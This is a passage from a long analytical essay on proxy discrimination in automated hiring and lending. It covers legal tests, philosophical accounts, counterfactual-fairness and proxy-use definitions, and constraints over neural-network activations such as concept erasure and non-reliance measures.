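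Nearly every predictive feature has some justification. A bank can say that postcodes help it forecast repayment, but race would help too, so predictive value alone can't justify using a feature. A stricter version of the test would require an employer to explain how a fact is relevant to the job, and to show that no fact less closely tied to the protected property would work as well.

US employment law has had a rule somewhat like this. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that workers first had to show that a policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer then had to show a legitimate business purpose, and the workers could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the federal guidelines on such claims unconstitutional and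 proposed a much lower bar for employers. The proposal would presume that hiring criteria relate to the job and leave employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones, so almost any feature useful to a model would pass.

### How much weight the evidence supports

A model can give too much weight even to a fact it has good reason to use. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured this in four language models. Each prompt described two simulated patients by numbers with clinical names, and the model chose which patient to prioritise. In the main version, eight of the twelve numbers always affected a patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values shifted with membership of a group that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers controlled how much of the variation in risk came from the proxies, from none to about a third.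 The prompt also listed eighty other patients with their risk scores, so the model could infer which numbers mattered.

To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao gave one patient in each pair the proxy values that the patient would have had in each group and changed nothing else. They compared how often the model chose that patient in the two versions, showing each pair in both orders, and averaged the difference over 99 pairs.

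Wu and Xiao needed a standard for how much reliance the eighty examples justified, so they fitted a reference learner, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same examples. Under its prior, each number's weight is probably close to zero, and fitting adjusts the weight to match the data. They then measured the regression's reliance in the same way.

When the proxies carried no information, the reference learner's reliance on them averaged zero. Reliance was about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As the researchers made the proxies more informative, the learner's reliance rose to 23 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. Across three of the models, it rose by an average of 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the learner's reliance.

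DeepSeek's figure was 24 points when the evidence warranted zero and 21 when it warranted 23. A test that checks only whether the decision changed would treat these cases alike. Comparing each figure with the warranted one shows that the first is all excess and the second is about right, though apparently by luck, since the model had barely adjusted to the evidence.

Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the numbers. Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information, but every model relied more on the proxies when the labels were ordered, by 5.3 to 16.7 points, although DeepSeek's difference may be chance. An auditor could run the same check on credit tiers or income bands. Checking accuracy instead would not be enough, because in one condition the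 models' reliance differed by up to 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by about two.

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records. When they randomly redrew patients' insurers and admission sources to match the other racial group, Sonnet's choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. But when they switched a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, its choices changed by 40.3 points, compared with the 10.4 points justified under the test's scoring rule.

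The reference learner had an advantage over the language models because the researchers told it the form of the risk rule and how noisy the scores were. A different learner would also give somewhat different figures. More importantly, the evidence can justify reliance that the law forbids, so the measure is most useful for facts that the constraint permits. For a proxy that the constraint covers, the permitted reliance is zero or whatever small tolerance the constraint allows.

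### Why the tests disagree

Hellman argues that no statistical, historical or purpose test can settle the matter by itself. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People use "proxy" for several different relationships, and nothing in the word's meaning makes one of them correct. In disputes about discrimination, what they want to know is whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected property.
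2. The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. If it means acting for a certain reason, only features that someone chose deliberately can be proxies. If it is enough that the property causes the treatment, a model can use proxies that nobody intended.
3. It also depends on why the law protects the property in the first place.
4. People disagree about both questions, so they will disagree about proxies too.

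She illustrates the second step with Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black candidate's qualifications lower and hires a White candidate. He does not discriminate by race on the first view, because race was not his reason, but he does on the second, because race caused his decision.

Hellman takes the causal view. She thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds tends to demean them, so a proxy counts if using it expresses something similar. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same as rejecting women. Refusing loans by postcode is less clear-cut, because what it expresses depends on how widely people associate the practice with past racial exclusion. A preference for first-generation students does not demean anyone in this way, so she would not treat it as a racial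 preference even if a college adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Bondi's memorandum forbids adopting such a preference for that purpose.

Hellman's own test suits features that people recognise. A screener might lower scores because of a combination of three hundred word frequencies. This could exclude as many women as a rule against Wellesley, but applicants could not find any message in it. She could answer that the exclusion itself becomes demeaning once people learn of it, but then her test would depend largely on the results.

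Gamal reaches a similar conclusion about race with a different argument. Almost everything correlates with race, so identifying proxies requires a criterion other than correlation. Courts have not supplied a consistent one. The Supreme Court treated Hawaiian ancestry as a proxy for race in a voting rule, while another federal court held that locked hair was not a proxy, partly because people can change their hairstyle. The court in the Chicago case accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies but not pending charges, although these also differ by race.

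Gamal next argues that race does not exist separately from its supposed proxies. American courts once decided people's race by their hair and ancestry, and late nineteenth-century census takers classified some people of mixed descent by whether they lived among White people or Native Americans. She therefore doubts a statistical method that includes race while training a model, then gives everybody the average value for race when making predictions. The method is meant to leave postcode with only its own, non-racial effect. If residence is part of what made someone Black or White, she argues, postcode has no separate non-racial effect. She concludes that choosing the proxies is a moral and political decision, which the law currently leaves largely to developers.

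The conclusion seems right, but it doesn't need such a strong premise about history. An auditor can measure how scores vary with the race that applicants report, even if that category has a messy history. Inconsistent rulings show only that judges have not agreed on a criterion, so a better one is still possible.

Gamal's discussion of Meta shows what can go wrong when a company chooses which proxies to restrict. Facebook had inferred users' "ethnic affinity" from their online behaviour and let advertisers hide housing advertisements from people with an African American affinity. In a 2022 settlement with the government, Meta agreed to remove targeting options that described protected groups or were related to them in meaning. The government may review the names of the remaining categories, but the settlement does not guarantee it access to how Meta assembles them. A category with a harmless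 name could still select much the same people as a removed one, and a constraint on a language model that lists its proxies by name has the same weakness.

### Four examples

The table applies the four tests to facts that a résumé screener might use. The entries are judgements about hiring for a typical American office job and could differ for loans or university admissions.

| Feature | Correlation | Predicts only through the property? | Chosen for that reason? | Own justification |
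| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode | Strong with race in segregated cities | No, it also reflects income | Not if the model found it | Weak |
| First-generation status | Moderate with race | Probably not | Sometimes in admissions, rarely in hiring | Weak for most jobs |
| Dialect | Strong with race for some dialects | Often | Rarely | Only if the job requires a particular style |
| Employment gap | Moderate with sex | No, skills can fade | Rarely | Some |

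Postcode should usually fall under the constraint, even if an employer says it predicts whether someone can get to work on time. The employer could ask about that directly on the application form.

First-generation status shows that the direction of the effect matters. The dispute over admissions is about colleges that favour these students, but a screener could lower an applicant's score because of a scholarship for first-generation students. Hellman's reasons for allowing the preference don't extend to this penalty, which might well express contempt for people from poorer families. The purpose test would miss the penalty, since nobody chose it. The status has little to do with most office work, so the employer loses almost nothing by barring its use.

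Dialect is a harder case. Suppose an applicant's covering letter contains features of African American English, which many Black Americans speak. A model trained on managers' past ratings might associate such letters with low ratings only because some managers marked down Black employees. The dialect would be a proxy even by Prince and Schwarcz's narrow test. If the job involves editing contracts, the employer needs someone who can write standard legal English, but an editing exercise would measure that skill better than a covering letter. A court that leaves hairstyles unprotected because people can change them might treat dialect the same way, so an employer that wants to protect dialect should name it in the constraint.

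An employment gap can indicate several protected properties. Women are more likely than men to have left work to care for children, and other people have gaps because of illness. The gap may still matter where skills go out of date quickly. A sensible rule would let the score depend on how recently an applicant used the relevant skill, with the same deduction whatever the reason for the break. It would bar any further penalty for the gap itself. Wu and Xiao's method could then check that the deduction is no larger than the evidence supports.

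The employer can add these decisions to its five-field form as a list of covered proxies and a list of permitted facts, with a reason for each. It also needs a general rule for combinations that nobody thought to list, which requires a measure of how strongly part of the model's computation tracks the property. Some facts will need to be split between the two lists. For example, Margaret's score may reflect her degree and her college's academic standing, but not the fact that the college admits only women.

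## Defining use: association with the property and influence on the output

To catch proxies that nobody listed, an employer needs a general definition of use. Most definitions in fairness research are based only on a model's inputs and outputs. They compare the score an applicant gets with the score that the same applicant, or similar applicants, would get as members of another group.

### The same person in another group

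Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every group a′. A is the protected property, X is everything else that the predictor's designers observe about the person, and U stands for background causes that nobody observes, such as temperament. The subscript A←a′ means "if the property were a′".

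To check whether a prediction meets the definition, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a diagram of what causes what with an equation for each effect. The analyst estimates U from the known facts about the person, changes A, and recalculates everything that depends on A, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it does not use race. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that race. An insurer that knows a driver's race can subtract the 1 for members of that race and set prices by aggressiveness alone, which is counterfactually fair.

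A predictor is counterfactually fair if it relies only on facts that the property doesn't cause, directly or indirectly. Few facts on a résumé qualify. Suppose Margaret has five years of experience but would have had six as a man, because she took a year off to care for a child. Screener A, which gives 10 points per year and ignores its sex number, is counterfactually unfair because it scores her 50 but would have scored her 60 as a man.

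Kusner and colleagues accept results like this because they want to remove the effects of historical bias from predictions. By their definition, even a perfect forecast of who will repay a loan is unfair if prejudiced employers made some borrowers more likely to default. Counterfactual fairness is too broad as a definition of use, however, because it makes the screener responsible for every effect that being a woman had on Margaret's career.

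### Permitting some causal routes

Path-specific versions of the definition let the property affect the decision along some causal routes but not others. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were accepted. Within departments, the rates were roughly equal, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, treats the effect of sex through the choice of department as fair, so only an effect along some other route would be unfair.

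*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the calculation. The analyst works through the diagram from causes to effects, using the other group's value along the barred routes and the person's actual value along the rest. If every route is barred, the result is the same as counterfactual fairness.

If the employer allows sex to affect the score through experience, Margaret's male counterpart keeps her five years of experience, but every other trace of her sex changes. Screener A scores them equally, so it passes. Screener B scores him ten points higher, so it fails. A researcher would reach the same verdicts by changing the sex number directly.

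The employer has to choose the permitted routes, just as it had to list the permitted facts. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) considers this an advantage of causal definitions, because it makes the value judgement explicit. The employer also needs a correct causal diagram, and even that may not be enough. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) gives a case in which the effect along a route cannot be calculated from the data because one variable is unmeasured.

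### Comparing similar people

Nobody can observe Margaret both as a woman and as a man, so data alone can't confirm that a model is counterfactually fair to her. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, propose a weaker requirement that is easier to test. They call it stratified invariance. A prediction meets it if, among people who share some measured characteristic S, changing the protected property Z would not change how the predictions are distributed:

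P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

The choice of S determines how strict the requirement is. If S is the same for everyone, only the distribution over the whole population has to match. If S captures everything else that makes predictions vary, the requirement becomes as strict as counterfactual fairness. Suppose equal numbers of women apply for design and engineering jobs, and scores are otherwise alike, but a screener adds 10 points for women who apply for design jobs and subtracts 10 for women who apply for engineering jobs. The average effect is zero, so a loose version of the test that compares averages would miss it. Using the job as S would show the 10-point difference within each job.

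The test is simple when S is an adjustment set, which roughly means that the property is as good as randomly assigned within each stratum. The auditor only needs to check that predictions are independent of the property within each stratum. In one of Cotta and Maddison's tasks, a model reads a biography and decides whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon. They use the person's real occupation as S, so they compare male nurses with female nurses and male surgeons with female surgeons.

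Cotta and Maddison also designed a prompting method to bring models closer to the requirement. The model rewrites the text without the protected property, adds back a randomly chosen value of it, and predicts from the result. It usually does this three times and takes the majority answer. The method reduced measured bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, while the best prompt that simply told a model to avoid bias reduced it in 14. The three models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B) are now old. The method's guarantee also requires the model to write exactly what the person's text would have been in the other group, which Cotta and Maddison call their strongest assumption.

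### Whether sex can change on its own

These definitions all involve changing a person's sex or race and seeing what follows. Some statisticians object that nobody can make such a change. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland summed up this objection in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Judea Pearl, whose causal diagrams fairness researchers use, replies that people can reason about changes they cannot make.

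Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a problem that would remain even if the change were possible. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that someone could alter one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for social categories, and their first example is religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. But these practices and beliefs are part of what makes someone Catholic, rather than separate effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now, and we would learn little about today's Catholics by studying those people.

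They argue that sex works the same way. A diagram of the Berkeley case shows sex as a cause of department choice, but the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They describe an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. So acting on sex is wrong because of its supposed side effects, and a calculation that holds those effects fixed leaves out what it was meant to measure.

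Defenders of causal methods have tried changing something other than race or sex itself. James Greiner and Rubin suggested in 2011 that experiments should change the decision-maker's perception of race. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) prefers to describe them as changing a signal of race. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers received otherwise similar résumés with typically Black or typically White names, and the names affected who got a callback, but only because employers took them as signs of race.

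Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Authentic paintings cost more because of social conventions, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But an experimenter can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, without first deciding what makes a painting authentic.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that these replies work. They argue that if a name is only a signal of sex, then so are a person's clothes, college and field of work, and little is left to make up sex itself. Appealing to an employer's perception of sex doesn't help either, because it is bound up with their perception of the person's college and work history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss perception again in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024).

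Mossé and colleagues' solution uses two levels of description. If a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, it does so both because the thing is red and because it is crimson. Being red doesn't cause a thing to be crimson, so the two don't belong in the same causal diagram. Sex could likewise be a summary of more detailed facts such as name, pronouns, dress and education. Changing someone's sex would then mean changing some of those facts.

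This leaves open which facts to change. Changing "Anne" to "Andrew" or Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia makes an applicant more likely to be a man, but the two changes might affect an employer differently. Mossé and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge which changes are relevant to discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are probably right that "the same applicant, but male" has no single meaning. But as Weinberger points out, a complaint of racial discrimination is much weaker if the person would have been treated the same had they been of another race, so such comparisons are hard to avoid entirely. A practical answer is for the specification to state which changes count. The difficulty also affects language models. Mossé and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of these models which conceded that it is hard to define what it would mean to change only a model's perception of an applicant's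 race.

### Looking for a step inside the program

Datta and colleagues avoid the need to imagine Margaret as a man. Their definition concerns the intermediate steps of a program, which an auditor can actually change. A program uses a proxy for a protected property if it contains a step that meets two conditions:

- The result of the step is strongly associated with the property.
- Changing that result while everything else stays the same can change the program's output.

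They explain the definition with four versions of the baby-products retailer, including the one that hides its targeting. Purchases of prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion suggest that a customer is pregnant, while purchases of alcohol and camping gear suggest that she is not.

| Case | Who gets the advertisements | Are they correlated with pregnancy? | Does an influential step track pregnancy? |
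| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy records show a pregnancy | Yes | Yes, the record |
| Inferred use | Customers who bought vitamins and lotion | Yes | Yes, the check for both purchases |
| No use | Customers who bought vitamins and camping gear | No | No |
| Masked use | Customers who appear pregnant, plus others who will ignore the advertisements | No | Yes, the check for vitamins and lotion |

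The masked case is the reason for examining the program. If half of all customers read the retailer's marketing, whether or not they are pregnant, the retailer can advertise to pregnant customers who read it and non-pregnant customers who don't, so that half of each group receives the advertisements. An experimenter who altered customers' purchases would see the advertisements change, but they would also change in the "no use" case.

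An auditor who compared only customers who read the marketing would find that, within this group, all the pregnant customers and no others get the advertisements. This comparison tests stratified invariance with readership as S. But the auditor would first have to guess that the retailer was using readership to hide the pattern. Someone with access to the program would not need to guess, because they could find the step that checks for vitamins and lotion.

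The association must hold in both directions, so that the step predicts the property and the property predicts the step. Without this requirement, a customer's entire purchase history would count as a proxy for pregnancy even in the "no use" case, because it predicts pregnancy. The requirement also isolates the part of an input that is associated with the property. If only the last digit of a postcode tracks race, a step that uses that digit is a proxy but the full postcode is not.

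### Measuring the two conditions

Few steps in real programs predict a property perfectly, and many have only a tiny effect, so Datta and colleagues measure both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. For the association between a step's result X and a property Z, they use

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about X and Z together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

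To measure influence, the auditor picks two people at random and runs the program on the first. The auditor then replaces the result of the step with the result it gave for the second person, and leaves everything else about the first unchanged. Influence is the probability that this changes the output. If p₁ is the step, p₂ is the rest of the program, and x and x′ are the two people, then

influence = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

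The auditor sets a threshold for each measure and flags every step that reaches both.

For example, suppose that half of a pool of applicants are women and that a step with two possible results matches an applicant's sex 90% of the time in each group. Knowing the sex leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the step's result, and knowing the result leaves 0.469 bits about the sex. The total uncertainty about both is 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.938/1.469, or about 0.36. Suppose also that changing the step's result would change the decision in 40% of cases, independently of the applicant's sex and the results involved. A randomly chosen replacement differs from the original result half the time, so the step's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

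A step that is right nine times out of ten thus scores only 0.36, so sensible thresholds are lower than one might expect. In one experiment, Datta and colleagues described a step that reached 0.1 on both measures as relatively strong proxy use.

The measures also work badly for rare facts. In the earlier pool of 10,000 applicants, 20 of the 5,000 women and none of the men attended women's colleges. If a screener rejects all 20 for that reason and would otherwise have invited them, the step that checks for a women's college has an association with sex of about 0.002 and an influence of at most 0.004. Amazon's recruiting tool could have marked down such graduates without either measure reaching any practical threshold.

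The definition lets the auditor choose a population in which a proxy is easier to detect. In a sample of those 20 women and 20 graduates of mixed colleges (10 men and 10 women), the association rises to 0.21 and the influence can reach 0.5. But the auditor has to suspect the colleges before drawing that sample, so an employer should still name obvious proxies in its specification.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

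Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on what a program computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- **Explicit use.** If the property is an input and can change the output, the program uses it.
- **Preprocessing.** If a program uses the property, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation from the other inputs that always gives the same value.
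- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference to whether the program uses the property.
- **Independence.** If a program's inputs are independent of the property, the program doesn't use it.

The proof uses three values, each 0 or 1. Let Z be the property and let X be a coin toss unrelated to it. Let Y be 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match.

1. A program takes Y and Z and returns 1 if they differ. Z can change the output, so the program uses Z by the explicit-use requirement.
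2. Add X as an input that the program ignores. It still uses Z by the dummy requirement.
3. Replace Y with a comparison of X and Z, which always gives the same value. The program still uses Z by the preprocessing requirement.
4. The program now compares X with Z, and then compares the result with Z again. The two comparisons cancel, so the output is always X. Z no longer has any effect, and the dummy requirement allows us to remove it. The program that remains simply returns X, and it should still use Z.
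5. But X is independent of Z, so this program doesn't use Z by the independence requirement. This is a contradiction.

Their own definition avoids the contradiction because it applies to a program as written. The long version in step 4 uses Z because one of its steps reads Z and affects what follows. A program that just returns X doesn't use Z, even though the two programs always give the same output. An auditor can therefore object to a step even when a later step cancels its effect.

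The explicit-use requirement also makes this definition conflict with counterfactual fairness. The insurer that subtracts the effect of race from a driver's taste for red cars is counterfactually fair, but it uses race by Datta and colleagues' definition because race is an input that changes the premium. An employer has to choose which definition to apply, though the law may require one of them. Coots and colleagues thought that adding race to a lending model would break the law even if it corrected the model's errors.

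### Who rules on each detected use

A detected use may still be acceptable. Datta and colleagues use the term "normative judgment oracle" for whoever reviews each detected step and decides whether it is appropriate. A program violates the rule only if it contains a step that the oracle rejects. They expect that in a large company, a compliance team with experts in law, ethics and technology would do this review.

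They acted as the oracle themselves in several experiments. In a model that predicted which secondary-school students' grades would suffer, low study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. They thought this could be allowed, since study time is clearly relevant to grades. In a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements, trained on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women, low education was a proxy for religion, which they considered potentially concerning.

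Another experiment used about 48,000 records from US census data to predict who had a high income, with marital status as the protected property. The first model relied on a field for relationship status, which revealed almost the same information as marital status. When the researchers removed that field and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy. Removing all three inputs could have made the model less accurate, so the researchers used software to replace only the parts that formed the proxy with constants, which left most of the model unchanged.

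Naming an oracle doesn't settle which proxies to bar, and two compliance teams could reach opposite conclusions about education and religion. The employer's lists of covered proxies and permitted facts would make the rulings more consistent. The oracle also has to understand what it is judging. It can read "Age 31 or under, with capital losses of at most $1,882.50", but it may not be able to interpret a combination of three hundred word frequencies.

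### What fails to carry over to a neural network

Datta and colleagues' software handles decision trees, linear models, random forests and rule lists. These models divide naturally into steps, such as the conditions in a tree, and the software checks every step. A neural network can be written in the same form, but they say the resulting program would be prohibitively large.

A faster computer would not solve this, because a neural network has no agreed list of steps. Screener A represents Margaret as (3, 5), where the numbers stand for sex and experience, and gives her 10 × 5 = 50 points. Written this way, the calculation has no step that uses sex. But someone could describe the same activation by the sum and the difference of the two numbers, both of which depend on sex. Margaret's sum is 8 and her difference is 5 − 3 = 2. A man with equal experience has the activation (1, 5), so his sum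 is 6 and his difference is 4. Screener A's score is then 5 × the sum + 5 × the difference, which is still 50 for both people.

Among applicants with equal experience, either the sum or the difference is enough to determine an applicant's sex, and each affects the score. By Datta and colleagues' definition, Screener A now uses sex twice, although the two effects cancel and no score has changed. For a decision tree, the auditor can use the steps written by the programmer or the training software. For a neural network, there is no reason to treat the original two numbers as the correct description, so whoever writes a rule about its activations must specify which directions or groups of numbers count as steps.

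A network can also spread a concept over many units, which are the individual numbers in an activation. If a thousand units are each weakly associated with sex and each have a negligible effect on the score, every unit falls below both thresholds, even if together they determine who gets an interview. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss such proxies. It could examine groups of units instead, but a thousand units form about 10³⁰¹ groups, far too many to check.

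Finally, the method assumes that the company will hand over the program and a representative set of data, and that it won't try to evade detection. A company that wanted to cheat could rewrite its program so that no single step tracked the protected property closely, without changing the outputs. Someone also has to supply labels for the property, which companies often don't collect. Datta and colleagues suggest that an auditor may have to infer a property such as pregnancy to check that the company isn't using it, and they argue that this is justified because the auditor has a different purpose.

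## Writing the constraint over a model's activations

A rule must specify both directions in a network's activations and the condition they must meet. An absence rule requires that no probe of a stated class can recover the protected property from the activations. A non-reliance rule allows the activations to encode the property but prohibits it from affecting the output. A conditional rule applies that prohibition only in certain contexts or for certain tasks.

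### Absence

An absence rule has to name a class of probes, because one kind of probe may detect a property that another misses. *LEACE* defines activations as guarding a property against a class of probes if no probe in the class predicts the property better than a constant guess, which ignores the activations. If 60% of applicants are women, the best constant guess gives every applicant a 60% chance of being a woman.

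A linear probe computes w·z + b from an activation z. Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·z means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding up the results. *LEACE* contains a proof that activations guard a property against all linear probes exactly when every group has the same average activation. The theorem scores probes by a convex loss, a penalty for errors under which the average of several predictions never costs more than those predictions cost on average. The usual losses for training probes are convex. For two groups, the argument runs as follows:

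1. Take any linear probe and replace each applicant's activation with their group's average. Since the probe is linear, each applicant now gets their group's average prediction.
2. Because the loss is convex, this replacement can't increase it.
3. If the two averages are equal, everyone now gets the same prediction, which is a constant guess. So the original probe was no better than a constant guess.
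4. If the averages differ, start from the best constant guess and tilt it slightly along the difference between them. This lowers the standard loss for classifiers, so some linear probe beats the guess.

A probe can often guess sex correctly even when both groups have the same average. Suppose nine women in ten have a sex number of 1, the tenth has −9, and every man has 0. Both groups average 0, but in a pool with equal numbers of men and women, guessing "woman" whenever the number is above 0.5 is correct 95% of the time. The theorem still holds because, under a convex loss, using the number would increase a linear probe's loss on the few women at −9 by at least as much as it reduces the loss on everyone else. An employer that cares about how often a probe guesses correctly should therefore include that in the rule.

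### What linear probes miss

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1. In group A the numbers are always equal, so the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). In group B they always differ, so it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the two options are equally common within each group, both groups average (0, 0), and the theorem applies. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 in group A and −1 in group B, so a probe that can multiply them identifies the group every time.

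Fel and colleagues found a similar result in an image model they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They used LEACE at a middle layer to equalise the average activations for land and water backgrounds. A new linear probe for the background then scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, because the layers in between can compute approximate products. An absence rule that covers only linear probes is therefore weak protection when the rest of the model is nonlinear.

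Even a linear classifier can recover the group if it chooses among more than two answers. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved that if log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities, can't recover a property from the activations, the decisions of a yes-or-no log-linear classifier can't reveal it either. The proof covers a simplified family of models that output only two different probabilities. The main idea is that a linear yes-or-no decision followed by a linear guess at the applicant's sex amounts to a single linear probe, so if the pair could recover sex, a linear probe could have done so directly.

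This guarantee fails when there are four answers. In the two-number example, a classifier can compute the scores z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + z₂, −z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and return the answer with the highest score. Each of the four possible activations gets a different answer, so the answer reveals the group.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an older language model. They used a linear method to remove gender from the activations, then built classifiers designed to leak it. These classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly when they had four to eight possible answers. Yes-or-no classifiers trained only to tell two professions apart leaked far less.

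A language model picks its next token with a log-linear classifier over thousands of possible tokens. Some researchers had assumed that because this last step is linear, it couldn't recover an erased property. The result shows that it can, at least in principle, although it took a search to find classifiers that leaked this much.

### Absence against every probe

The strictest absence rule applies to all probes, so the activations must be statistically independent of the property. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, re-encode each activation in a form that should be independent of the property. They state that the new form loses only information about the property if it is in fact independent and if the original activation can be rebuilt exactly from the new form and the property's value.

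Their proof assumes that everything else in the activation was independent of the property before erasure. Résumés rarely meet this condition. If the women in a pool have more experience on average than the men, experience partly predicts sex, and no method can remove all the information about sex while keeping all the information about experience. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from the assumption caused only small losses. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information can remain after perfect erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tracks how much less useful the activations become as erasure proceeds.

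An absence rule can conflict with the task the activations are used for, even if the rule only covers linear probes. Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for an engineering post have an engineering degree, and a degree adds 10 points to anyone's score. Degrees then raise the men's average score by 6 points and the women's by 2. If the score is a linear function of activations that guard sex, both groups must have the same average score. This is only possible if each woman gets 4 points more than a man with the same qualifications.

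*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves the general result. When a property is associated with the outcome a linear score is meant to predict, the score cannot predict anything if its averages are equal between groups that differ in the property, both across the whole population and among people with the same outcome. An employer that wants equally qualified people to be treated equally could therefore demand that information about sex be absent among applicants with the same qualifications, but should not demand this across the whole pool. Knowing an applicant's qualifications would still help someone guess their sex, but the activations would not improve that guess.

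An audit of the whole population can miss information that remains detectable within subgroups. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, trying to erase from the activations whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The diagnosis applied to 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure across all the images, detecting tubes from the activations was less accurate than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure appeared to have worked. But among images with the same diagnosis, tubes could still be detected from the activations.

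Absence also depends on what else a reader of the activations knows. In the two-number example, if the second number is deleted, no probe can recover the group from the first, but someone who learns the second number elsewhere can still recover the group. In a language model, another token's activation could provide the missing information, and later layers can combine it with this one. An absence rule should therefore apply jointly to all the tokens that the readout draws on.

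### Non-reliance

A non-reliance rule constrains the readout. Let s(z) be the score the readout gives to activation z, and let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The rule requires s(z) to stay the same when z moves along v. If the model answers in words, s can be, for example, the gap between its scores for "invite" and "reject".

Fel and colleagues list several ways to measure a violation, including these three:

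- **Gradient.** How fast the score changes as z starts to move along v, written ∇s(z)·v.
- **Deletion.** How much the score changes when the part of z along v is removed, which is s(z − (z·v)v) − s(z).
- **Swap.** How much the score changes when z takes the value along v of another applicant, z̃, which is s(z + (z̃·v − z·v)v) − s(z).

For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, the three expressions simplify to

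gradient = w·v

deletion = −(z·v)(w·v)

swap = (z̃·v − z·v)(w·v)

All three measures contain the factor w·v. If applicants differ along v, the other factors can't be zero for everyone, so each measure is zero across the pool exactly when w·v = 0.

The simplest case is v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). Even if the first number reveals every applicant's sex, it doesn't affect the score, because w·v = 0. Both screeners keep the same v. Screener A has w = (0, 10), so w·v is still 0. Screener B has w = (−5, 10), so w·v = −5. The table applies the three measures to Margaret, whose activation is (3, 5). The last column gives the average squared violation in a pool where half the applicants have her activation and half are men with activation (1, 5).

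| Measure | Screener A, Margaret | Screener B, Margaret | Screener B, average square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | −5 per unit | 25 |
| Deletion, giving (0, 5) | 0 | +15 | 125 |
| Swap with a man, giving (1, 5) | 0 | +10 | 50 |

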